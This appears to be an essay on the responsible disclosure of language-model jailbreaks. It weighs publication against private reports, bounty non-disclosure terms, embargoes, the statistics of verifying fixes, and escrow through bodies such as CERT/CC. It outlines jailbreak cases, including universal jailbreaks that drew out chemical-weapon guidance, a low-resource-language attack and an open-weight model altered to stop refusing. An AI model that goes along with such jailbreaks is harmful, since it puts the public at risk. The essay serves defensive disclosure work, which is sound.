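Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks also spiked when a vendor patched a flaw that had not been public before. Attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, then go after customers who haven't installed it. This risk mostly doesn't apply to a hosted model, because the developer can apply a new filter to everyone at once and attackers can't download the filter to take it apart. So waiting for a fix before publishing gives more protection with a jailbreak than with an ordinary software flaw.

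### When publication favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe set out a general way to think about this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that AI researchers had taken many of their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. That result depends on conditions that may not hold in AI.

Attackers benefit less from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders benefit more if publication brings in more people to work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if it is easy to distribute. Software flaws often meet these three conditions because many programmers can help write a patch, the patch usually works, and customers can install it over the internet. But if research shows how to exploit a weakness in human biology or in people's trust in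 what they see, there may be no comparable fix.

A jailbreak for a hosted model falls somewhere between these. The developer can deploy a fix instantly, as with software, but the prompt takes no skill to use, so attackers can easily adopt it. Outsiders who read it can test the model and suggest a remedy, but they can't retrain the model or change its filters. Publishing the prompt therefore gives attackers a finished tool, while most defenders only learn about the problem. The developer, the only defender who can repair the model, could have received the prompt by email instead.

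It is less clear how well the available solutions work. Developers can block more than one prompt at a time. Kumari cites Anthropic's report that its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers, cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% in tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. That is a large improvement, but a 4.4% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

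If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a web server, the server's maker can at least patch it, but no patch exists if the model gives someone working instructions for a chemical weapon. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument therefore supports much more caution about publishing the prompt that produces the weapon instructions, even if the developer could block both prompts on the same day.

### The case for publishing in full

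Some people would still publish the prompt at once, arguing that companies fix what embarrasses them. There is good evidence for this from software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Suppose a developer takes 50 days on average to fix a jailbreak reported privately, and publication multiplies the daily chance of a fix by 2.5, cutting the average to 20 days. If no attacker has the prompt, publication creates 20 days of danger. If a few attackers already have it, publication shortens their access by 30 days but gives everyone else access for 20. The faster fix justifies publishing only if the attackers who already have the prompt are much more dangerous than the people who would get it from the tester.

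The tester can also put pressure on the developer while the prompt is still private, by setting a date after which she will publish it. This works only if the threat is credible, which it isn't if she has signed an agreement never to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that when vendors treat researchers badly, some will publish anyway, to force a fix or in retaliation. They cite an independent researcher who recently released six Microsoft vulnerabilities.

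Letting others check the finding is a better argument for publishing the full prompt. Souly and colleagues could rerun the Scots Gaelic jailbreak without anyone's approval. A rerun needs only a few competent people, which is the usual argument against giving the prompt to the whole internet, but someone has to choose them. Readers may suspect a tester of choosing friends, or a developer of choosing people who depend on its contracts. Publishing the prompt avoids this problem because anyone can run it. For a jailbreak with little capability gain, this benefit may well be larger than the danger.

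The remaining argument is that attackers will find the prompt anyway, but how likely that is depends heavily on the model. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models under the same conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models, across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, and none against the two strongest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar split in research by one of them, where the jailbreaks needed only combinations of simple, public techniques.

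Hiding one jailbreak protects very little when a model has hundreds. Publishing it doesn't achieve much either, since the developer could block that prompt and leave the others working. The case for secrecy is strongest for a jailbreak of one of the robust models. The same attacks produced no jailbreaks of those models, so a working prompt is scarce and attackers may need a long time to find another.

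An attacker may not need to jailbreak a robust model. If a weaker model gives him the same help, a rare jailbreak for the robust one adds little to what he can do. The tester should therefore try her harmful requests on other models, with and without public jailbreaks, before concluding that her prompt is dangerous.

### Open-weight models

An embargo achieves little for an open-weight model, because nobody can repair the copies already in use. A prompt that works on them today will still work after a 90-day embargo, so the tester has to decide whether it should ever be published.

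Publishing the prompt helps others check the findings more with a downloadable model than with a hosted one, and the benefit lasts, because anyone with suitable hardware can rerun the test on exactly the same model.

The added danger is often smaller, because an attacker who can alter a downloaded model so that it stops refusing may not need a prompt. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI. As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. After Anthropic's testers altered their copy, it refused only 6% of them. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and was campaigning for regulation at the time, but its tests aren't the only evidence, since altered models of this kind are easy to find online.

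Not every attacker can do this. Tom's Hardware notes that running the altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take enormous computing power. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company and can't alter the parameters, so a jailbreak prompt would give them an ability they don't already have. A short embargo would give the hosting company time to add filters.

A prompt written for an open-weight model may also work on hosted ones. An embargo is pointless for the open-weight model, which nobody can fix, but the developers of hosted models could block the prompt if they learned of it before attackers did. The tester should therefore check whether the prompt works on hosted models before she publishes it, or at least tell their developers first.

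A jailbreak of a hosted model adds little to what an attacker can do if he can get nearly the same help from a capable open-weight model without working safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos, the company's restricted model. As in the Log4Shell example, a prompt that is too dangerous to publish in spring may add almost no capability by autumn, and the tester should then reconsider whether to keep it secret.

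The findings below are invented, and each decision assumes that the tester has checked the facts in its row.

| Finding | What publication would add | Chance of a fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model finds simple software flaws that free scanners also find | Almost no new capability, and a claim that anyone can check | Good, but a stricter filter would block more honest programmers | Tell the developer, then publish the prompt and the answers |
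| A robust hosted model gives expert-level help with chemical weapons after months of specialist work by the tester | A scarce tool that novices could use at once, with harm that no later fix can undo | Uncertain, though the developer can apply a fix to all users together | Report privately and withhold the prompt, the dangerous requests and the answers, even after a fix |
| An open-weight model writes crude phishing emails, and the prompt fails on hosted models | Little, because altered copies without safeguards are already online | None for copies in use, though hosting companies can add filters | Warn the hosting companies, then publish the prompt so that anyone can rerun the test |

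## Reporting the prompt privately to the developer

A tester who keeps her prompt from the public will usually still want to give it to the developer, because nobody else can repair a hosted model. A private report may get the jailbreak fixed and earn her credit or money. But the public can't check anything until somebody publishes, and under some reporting terms she is never allowed to, so she should read the terms before she sends the prompt.

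### Finding a channel

Developers invite reports of ordinary software flaws more readily than reports of jailbreaks. Many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any bug bounty they run. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty, but in the May 2026 version of the policy it asks testers to email them to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate the problem.

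Google thinks jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, and it relies on the reporting buttons in its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and can't find out what happened next. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, but warns that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who tried the buttons, found no way to describe the method used to get an answer.

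The volume of reports may be another reason for caution about inviting jailbreaks, although Google doesn't give it as a reason for excluding them. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, its security bounty now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. An open invitation to send in jailbreaks would presumably attract many long, duplicate reports too.

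Rivasseau (2026) reported one family of jailbreaks to three companies and describes their responses in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*. He emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful feedback. He then wrote to researchers whose addresses he found on Anthropic's papers, and one promised to pass his detailed report to the right teams. OpenAI replied within days to a form he submitted on 20 May. He sent its support staff a verbatim transcript, and they forwarded his findings to the teams responsible. Google didn't reply to either of his two reports, which he sent through Gemini's reporting tool on 20 May.

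Rivasseau writes that he found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic. But Anthropic had listed its separate address by 7 May, in the part of its security policy that explains what the bounty doesn't cover. If a researcher who was looking for a channel missed it, other testers probably will too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also had to contact people they knew at the developers to get their findings noticed, and most testers don't know anyone there.

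In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address for reporting problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to such silences, because a written record of a known danger could help plaintiffs prove negligence. That motive is plausible, but an understaffed inbox could also explain the lack of response.

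Even an automated reply gives the tester dated evidence that her report arrived. If she later publishes a false date, the company can contradict her using its own email records.

### Reading the terms before signing

A tester who joins a bounty gets her report read and has a chance of payment, but she may have to give up control over what she publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology, and both require testers to promise secrecy in a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out its terms. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that its bounty would become a permanent private programme, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) shows what the agreement covered in the previous round. The terms for the other channels in the table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description.

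| Channel | Who can report | Payment | What the tester may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty (March 2026) | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that she takes part; anything else needs permission |
| OpenAI's biology bounty (July 2026) | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | In the April round, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
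| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5 (August 2026) | Anyone, without such an agreement | None | The finding, once she has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
| Google's in-product reports (August 2026) | Any user | None | No embargo to negotiate, because nobody replies |
| SpaceXAI's safety address (August 2026) | Anyone | None mentioned | No embargo to negotiate unless somebody replies |

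Under Anthropic's biology terms, a participant needs consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", while the company may use and publish whatever she submits indefinitely. If she finds a universal jailbreak in March and Anthropic fixes it in April, Anthropic can announce this without her consent, but she can't announce it without Anthropic's. Unless it does, the public learns at most that she took part, which doesn't distinguish her from participants who found nothing.

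The developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed is dangerous, and an attacker could also use the harmful biological questions that Anthropic gives participants and the details of its filters, which it wants to keep private. These reasons justify withholding the prompt, the questions and the answers, but not forbidding a participant to say that she found a universal jailbreak and that the company has fixed it.

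Users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round have no recourse if the company rejects their submissions. If the company considers a jailbreak too weak to reward, it has less reason to keep it secret, yet the participant must still do so. A company could therefore reject an embarrassing finding and still prevent its disclosure. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out under these terms.

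Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let the tester describe her work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. She could also inform governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals.

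Anthropic's cyber programme is already close to this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, since the company set it up after the US government had shut down access to Fable 5. There may also be a better reason for treating biology differently, since no software patch protects anyone from instructions for a biological weapon. That would explain why Anthropic keeps biological answers secret, but not why it stops participants from mentioning jailbreaks it has fixed.

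Before signing anything, a tester can ask for written permission to publish the date, the model version and a general description after the fix. If the developer refuses, she has to weigh the reward and better access against the loss of any public evidence. She can also publish a commitment to her record, such as a hash, before she applies, because afterwards even a hash might count as information about the programme.

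### Legal risk to the tester

Someone who tries to get harmful answers out of a model may be breaking the developer's usage policy, in which case reporting the prompt also means admitting the violation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some researchers may not feel safe reporting at all.

In ordinary software security, many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who research flaws in good faith and follow the company's rules. Anthropic makes this promise in its security policy, but it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a tester who emails one to the separate address can't be sure that the promise covers her. Anthropic also doesn't promise to leave her account open, and she can't rerun her test without an account. A developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

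One advantage of the restrictive bounty programmes is that participants have less to fear, because the developer has authorised their tests. Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of its latest model with the current filters, for authorised testing only. Someone who stumbles on a jailbreak in ordinary use doesn't have that authorisation when she finds it.

Non-profit evaluators have begun to put pressure on developers that don't protect testers. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, Transluce normally warns a developer before publishing a serious flaw. It may skip the warning if the developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives developers a reason to protect testers, but it could harm the users of a developer that isn't warned. To limit that risk, Transluce reserves the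 right to withhold details that would do more harm than good.

To qualify for Anthropic's safe harbour, a researcher must report unconditionally and without threats, so the wording of a deadline matters too. A tester who writes "fix this in 60 days or I publish" may seem to be making a threat. It is safer to tell the developer that she publishes all her findings after 60 days, especially if she has already posted that policy on her website.

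### Sending the evidence

Only the developer can look for the conversation in its logs, if it keeps any, and rerun the prompt on the exact model version after withdrawing that version from the public. The tester should therefore give the exact times, the account she used and any conversation identifiers, and ask the company to preserve the logs and the model version. She should ask in her first message, since companies often delete logs after a set period.

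The developer needs the full prompt and the settings, but not necessarily the dangerous answer. If the jailbreak is reliable, its staff can produce the answer themselves, which is safer than leaving weapon instructions in several people's email. Barton-Cooper redacted the chemical weapon evidence in his report to SpaceXAI. He and Gleave mention the report's screenshots but don't say whether he included the prompt. Without it, the company could have searched its logs but could not have rerun the jailbreak.

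If the tester has published a commitment, she should put the hash in her report. The developer can then cite that hash when it confirms or disputes the finding, and the public will know that both sides are talking about the same text.

The tester may also want to hold back some variants of the prompt. A developer can block the wording it received without blocking the method, and a tester who has sent every variant has none left to check for this. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some attack prompts for this purpose. Suppose a tester has 30 working variants, sends 20 and keeps 10. If all 20 fail after the developer announces a fix but eight of the other 10 still work, the fix has done little to block the method. If all 30 fail, the fix probably covers at least close variants of the prompt.

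The developer may be able to undermine this check by finding the tester's private variants in its logs and training against them, since she has already run them on its computers. She can instead write new variants after the fix, but if one fails, it may just be a bad prompt, because she can't show that it would have worked before the fix.

### Warning several developers

Rivasseau's jailbreaks worked on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so he reported them to all three. If a tester tells only one company, its competitors' users stay exposed, and the tester may have to wait much longer to publish safely.

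A non-disclosure agreement can restrict whom a researcher tells about a jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it is unclear whether a participant in either biology bounty may report the same jailbreak to a second developer. The rules of Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly allow this. The safest order is to contact every affected developer through open channels on the same day and consider a bounty only afterwards. A researcher who does this could lose the reward if a bounty accepts only unreported jailbreaks, so she should check the rules first.

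The companies can also warn each other under an agreement the Frontier Model Forum arranged for its members to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Until it does, a tester can't know whether a report to one member will reach the others. Transluce keeps the option of directly notifying other developers and companies that host the affected models.

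A second developer can also help check the claim by running the prompt on its own model and, if its rival's usage policy allows, on the rival's model too. It has no reason to play down a competitor's weakness, although it may be tempted to exaggerate it. If two competing companies independently confirm that the same prompt works, readers have much less reason to suspect that either is protecting its reputation.

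More recipients also mean more chances of a leak, and the prompt stays dangerous until the slowest company fixes the problem. If one company fixes it in a week and another never answers, the tester can report the first company's fix without naming the second. She should describe the method only vaguely, because readers may guess that it still works elsewhere.

### Agreeing an embargo

Embargoes for ordinary software flaws are getting shorter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will shorten its wait before publishing flaws it finds in other people's software. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and all others after 45. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the wait stays at seven days.

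Anthropic gives two reasons. AI models help developers write fixes faster, and they make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw before a long embargo ends. The rise in duplicate reports at Google fits the second reason. As more people use AI to search for jailbreaks, testers may well find the same ones independently more often too, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

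A deadline doesn't guarantee a fix. Anthropic still hasn't published serious reports that it sent to software maintainers more than 90 days ago. The deadline in its own policy has passed, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days.

Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before releasing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It will cut this to 30 days in January. A tester with a jailbreak for a hosted model seldom needs such a wait, since the model's users have nothing to install. If she has checked the fix and the prompt doesn't work on other models, she could publish within days.

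Transluce waits up to 60 days after notifying the developer of a publicly available system before publishing. It will generally wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. The policy covers universal jailbreaks and other severe safeguard failures for which a specific fix is feasible. For problems such as flattery or manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any notice, partly because publicity may help people choose a safer product and is of little use to criminals.

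Transluce's time limit applies to the finding as a whole, and the organisation can still withhold dangerous details after the limit expires. An individual tester can do the same by setting a firm date for announcing that the jailbreak exists and deciding separately whether to publish the prompt. The developer then can't silence her by delaying, and she isn't committed to publishing a dangerous prompt.

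Anthropic's rules for disclosing flaws in other companies' software contrast awkwardly with its rules for disclosing jailbreaks of its own models. When it finds a serious flaw in someone else's software, it normally publishes after 30 days, whether or not a fix is ready, though it makes exceptions for fixes that are unusually hard to deploy. Someone who finds a jailbreak through its biology bounty needs the company's permission to speak about it, even after the fix. The greater danger of biological information explains some of the difference. But the company plainly accepts that deadlines put useful pressure on whoever has to write the fix, and its own bounty participants can't apply that pressure.

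If the developer doesn't answer, the tester should try another channel well before her deadline. Anthropic plans to turn to an outside coordinator if a software maintainer doesn't answer its first report within 15 days, down from 30.

### Whether reports lead to fixes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. If, as they argue, a few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, a single good report can protect users against many prompts that nobody has reported.

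It is much harder to find out how often this happens. Developers don't routinely publish how many jailbreak reports they receive or how long they take to act. Anthropic's 18 days for the filter on Fable 5 is one of the few public figures, but the company was then working under a government order and its newest model was offline. An ordinary tester shouldn't expect the same speed. Even Gleave, who works with several developers, finds that they set their own timetables and don't promise to act on a finding.

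Rivasseau's experience shows that someone who reports a prompt may learn little about the report's effect. By 5 June, about two weeks after his reports to Google, the Gemini model he had tested was giving shorter and less detailed harmful answers. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 with a restriction he had recommended in his report. He would like to believe his report contributed, but he doesn't claim to know. Anthropic may have planned the restriction long before, and Google may have changed its model for unrelated reasons.

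A tester can reduce this uncertainty by running her saved prompts at regular intervals, such as daily, from the day she reports. If the success rate stays near 80% for three weeks and drops to zero the day after the developer says it has deployed a filter, the filter is the likely explanation. A slow decline with no announcement is much harder to explain. She should also run some harmless requests in the same area to check whether the model now refuses those too, which would mean the fix was too broad.

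The researcher needs many tries to show that a jailbreak no longer works. If she runs the prompt 100 times after the fix and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be almost 3% by the usual 95% standard, since 0.97^100 is about 5%. This assumes the tries are independent. At 3% per try, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher should therefore say how many times she tried the prompt when she reports that it no longer works.

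### When the developer's answer counts as verification

When a prompt is reported privately, only the developer checks the claim against itself. The developer has better evidence than anyone else but also a strong interest in the result. How much readers should trust its answer depends largely on whether the answer hurts or helps the company.

A developer's admission that a jailbreak worked is good evidence that it did. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new filters. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 researchers took part, with over 300,000 chat interactions, and four teams shared $55,000 after proving universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source. But a company gains little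 by paying for jailbreaks that didn't work, so readers can accept that these did without seeing them, though they can't judge how dangerous the answers were.

A developer's silence is usually only weak evidence that a report is false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the developer publicly confirms one in ten true reports and one in a hundred false ones. If the developer confirms this report, the chance that the claim is true rises from 50% to 91%. If it says nothing, the chance falls only to 48%. If the developer instead confirmed nine in ten true reports, silence would lower the chance to about 9%. SpaceXAI's silence towards Barton-Cooper is therefore hardly any evidence against his claim, because nothing suggests that the company usually confirms true reports.

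Disputes about severity need closer reading because the developer may concede part of the claim. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had identified software vulnerabilities and in one case had produced code showing how to exploit one. Readers can rely on this admission. To support its view that the jailbreak was minor, Anthropic said every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, and named eight of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

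That argument served Anthropic's interests, but it was specific enough for others to disprove. Anyone who had the original report could run the same test on GPT-5.5 without Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government and with partners including Amazon, so at least some outsiders could have objected. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its agreement would carry less weight than a competitor's. The general public couldn't repeat the test without the prompts.

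Another dispute over Fable 5 left readers with much less information. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes a researcher who published a claimed jailbreak soon after the launch. Anthropic replied that the technique didn't amount to defeating the model's safety systems. At the time of the article, neither side had fully disclosed the technical details, so readers had no good reason to favor either one. Anthropic and the researcher may have agreed about what the model had written and disagreed only about whether to call it a jailbreak.

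The most useful confirmation would be public, dated and specific. For example, a developer might write that on 3 March it ran the prompt with a given hash 100 times on a named model version, and that 64 answers broke its rules according to a stated judge. It might add that it deployed a filter on 20 March, after which the prompt failed in all 1,000 further tries. Outsiders could match the hash to the tester's commitment and compare the developer's figures with the tester's. They would still have to trust the developer about the repair, because a company that admits to a jailbreak has a strong incentive to say it has fixed it.

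A private email from the company saying "thanks, we've reproduced this" gives the public weaker evidence than a published statement would. The tester can quote the email if her agreement allows, but readers must trust her quotation. She should ask the company to publish its own confirmation or to give her written permission to publish the email. Emails often carry a digital signature from the sender's mail server, so if she keeps the original file, an expert may be able to confirm that the message came from the company. A screenshot doesn't preserve the signature.

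A bounty payment is also some evidence that a jailbreak works, since the company has looked at the prompt, probably run it, and decided it was worth thousands of dollars. But under the biology bounties' agreements, the tester can't tell anyone about the jailbreak without the company's consent, so some of the best evidence about universal jailbreaks never reaches the public.

### Publishing after the report

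When the embargo ends, the tester should publish the history of her report along with the finding. Rivasseau's log is a good model. It lists the month or day he reported to each company, the channel he used and the response. Outsiders can't see the emails, but the companies have them and could object if he had misrepresented the exchange. He is keeping his code private until the developers have adequate protections in place.

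The log should separate what the developer confirmed, disputed and ignored. If the developer agrees that the prompt worked but calls the answers harmless, readers need to know that only the harm is in doubt, because a subject expert might settle that from the answers alone. If the developer claims a fix, the tester should say how many of her own attempts failed afterwards and whether they included variants she hadn't sent the developer.

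Google will automatically publish some reports of ordinary security flaws if they are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn the researcher at least $10,000. Each report will appear no sooner than 30 days after the fix, and the researcher can stay anonymous and propose edits before then. Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks, but a jailbreak programme could work the same way if the prompts and dangerous answers were removed from the published reports. Testers would no longer need permission to publish, and the public would see findings even when they embarrassed the developer.

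For now, publication depends on what the tester agreed to and on whether the developer replies. If the developer doesn't reply, or disputes the severity without giving details, the tester can publish an accurate log, but readers still have only her word that the jailbreak works. She then needs someone other than the developer to run the prompt, which is one reason Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse for such reports.

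## Lodging the prompt with a trusted third party

In an escrow arrangement, the tester gives her prompts to a third party, which checks them, reports what it found and releases them later under stated conditions. No organisation appears to offer all of this for jailbreaks yet, but several do parts of it, and biologists have a working scheme for a similar kind of secret.

### How escrow would work

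A full escrow would have six steps:

1. The tester deposits her prompts and her complete test record. The holder publishes a dated notice of the deposit, including the hash if she has made a commitment.
2. The holder decides who may see the material, after checking who they are and why they want it.
3. Its staff rerun every prompt on the model version named in the record, with the same settings.
4. Experts grade a sample of the new answers for real harm.
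5. The holder publishes a signed statement of what it confirmed and what it couldn't.
6. It releases the prompts on a set date or after a set event, such as the model's retirement.

If holders announced only the claims they confirmed, a tester with a weak jailbreak could try one holder after another until one confirmed it, and nobody would hear about the rejections. A public notice of each deposit lets readers ask how the check ended.

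The holder should also decide in advance what counts as a working jailbreak. OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems excludes jailbreaks, but it requires attacks that hijack the company's AI agents to succeed at least half of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). That threshold may suit a company choosing which reports to pay for, but an escrow holder should publish the actual success rate. A jailbreak that works once in ten tries would fall below OpenAI's threshold but still be useful to an attacker who keeps trying.

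The type of account can change the result too. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program adjusts Claude's safeguards so that security professionals can do legitimate defensive work. A jailbreak that succeeds from an account in the program may fail for everyone else. The holder should use an ordinary customer's account, preferably one that the developer can't recognise.

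Escrow can keep a prompt from the public, but not from a hosted model's developer, which may find the reruns in its logs.

### How many answers an expert should grade

Rerunning the prompts takes little work. If the holder runs 20 prompts 50 times each, a script can collect the 1,000 answers and a second language model can pick out the plain refusals. An expert then has to decide whether a fluent answer would really help someone build a weapon, and this step takes the most work. The Scots Gaelic bomb instructions were useless, but they would have got past a script that looked for refusals.

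Suppose a tester deposits 20 prompts and claims that they all work, but 4 of them produce only fluent nonsense. The holder can afford to have an expert grade the answers to 8 prompts, which it picks at random. The expert misses the problem entirely if all 8 come from the 16 prompts that do work. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 prompts from those 16 and 125,970 ways to choose 8 from all 20, so the chance is

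C(16, 8) / C(20, 8) = 12,870 / 125,970 ≈ 10%.

If the expert grades 12 prompts, the chance of missing every bad prompt falls to 1,820 / 125,970, or about 1.4%. Grading 50% more prompts makes the mistake seven times less likely. The table gives the chance for other numbers.

| Prompts graded, out of 20 | If 1 is bad | If 2 are bad | If 4 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 63% | 38% |
| 8 | 60% | 35% | 10% |
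| 12 | 40% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 16 | 20% | 3% | 0.02% |

If the expert approves every prompt in a sample, that supports a claim that most of the prompts work, but it is poor evidence that they all do. With a sample of 8, the holder can say with 95% confidence only that at least 15 of the 20 prompts work. With a sample of 12, it can say that at least 18 do.

These figures assume that the tester can't influence the sample. If she chooses which prompts the expert sees, she will choose her best. The holder's staff can also bias the result by picking the most alarming of the 50 answers to each prompt, because the grade would then overstate what the jailbreak usually produces. They should draw the answers at random too, after removing the refusals, and report the number of refusals.

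The signed statement can then be short. It might record that the holder received 20 prompts on 2 May and ran each one 50 times on a named model version on 3 May, that each prompt got past the safeguards in 31 to 48 of its 50 tries, and that two chemists graded answers to 12 of the prompts and found all 12 dangerous. It should also name whoever paid for the check.

### Organisations that could hold the prompts

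CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, comes closest to this role because it has already rerun a jailbreak and published the result. Dave Kuszmar found the jailbreak in ChatGPT. OpenAI received notice of it on 16 December 2024, and 45 days later CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). CERT/CC's staff had replicated the jailbreak several times in a row. ChatGPT removed their prompt and told them it violated the usage policies, but still answered it.

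Readers thus had confirmation from an organisation that had neither found the jailbreak nor built the model. The note outlines the method without printing the exact prompts. But it gives no success rate and mentions no expert who judged whether the answers were dangerous.

CERT/CC's second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025), covers two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. It lists eight affected services for one and seven for the other, and credits both finders by name. Five companies had 50 days' notice before publication, Meta had 38 and X had 17.

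The second note is weaker as verification. It doesn't mention any rerun by CERT/CC. It says various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but of the seven companies listed, only DeepSeek has a statement on record. The note also names DeepSeek among the services affected by the first jailbreak, but later marks it "Not Affected" by the same jailbreak. An escrow holder would have to record who ran the prompt on each service, the date and the result.

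The note shows that CERT/CC can publish a finding without the vendors' cooperation, since it published this one with no statement on record from six large companies. A tester who signs up for one of the biology bounties gives up this option.

Since July 2026, testers have been able to report flaws to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI, a single form that turns their answers into a standard report and can send it to many developers, agencies and databases at once. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) built the form after comparing 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems. Only three channels allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts and the university's AI security incident team review the reports CERT/CC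 receives and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. CERT/CC can also issue a public note.

FLARE-AI delivers reports but doesn't keep them. A report stays on the tester's computer unless she chooses to send it somewhere. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the tool as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations at first. A tester can use it to reach a trusted third party, but that third party has to store the prompts and rerun them.

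Government institutes have more experience of testing frontier models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both examine some models before launch, by agreement with the developers, so they might get access to a version that the public can no longer use. CAISI has also run its own tests of Fable 5. But neither institute appears to accept prompts from outside testers and publish a verdict, and an institute that depends on developers for early access has a reason not to embarrass them.

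The members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange jailbreaks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out the arrangement in March 2025 and restricted it to member companies. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared whole repositories of jailbreaks, and the Forum intended to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. The Forum has the secure channels and legal agreements that an escrow would need. But the companies sharing the prompts are the ones whose models the prompts break, and they share everything in confidence, so a member that learns a public claim is true has no duty to say so.

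| Possible holder | Independence | Access to models | Expertise | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | University centre whose notes the US government sponsors | Public versions, judging by its notes | Long experience with software flaws; would need outside experts in biology and chemistry | Publishes even when vendors don't comment |
| FLARE-AI | Academic project that consulted developers | None | Relies on the organisations that receive its reports | None; the tester decides where a report goes |
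| CAISI and AISI | Government bodies that work with developers | Some models before launch | Strong in testing AI models | Can publish, though agreements with developers may limit what they say |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry body | Members' own models | Members' safety teams | Keeps shared jailbreaks confidential |

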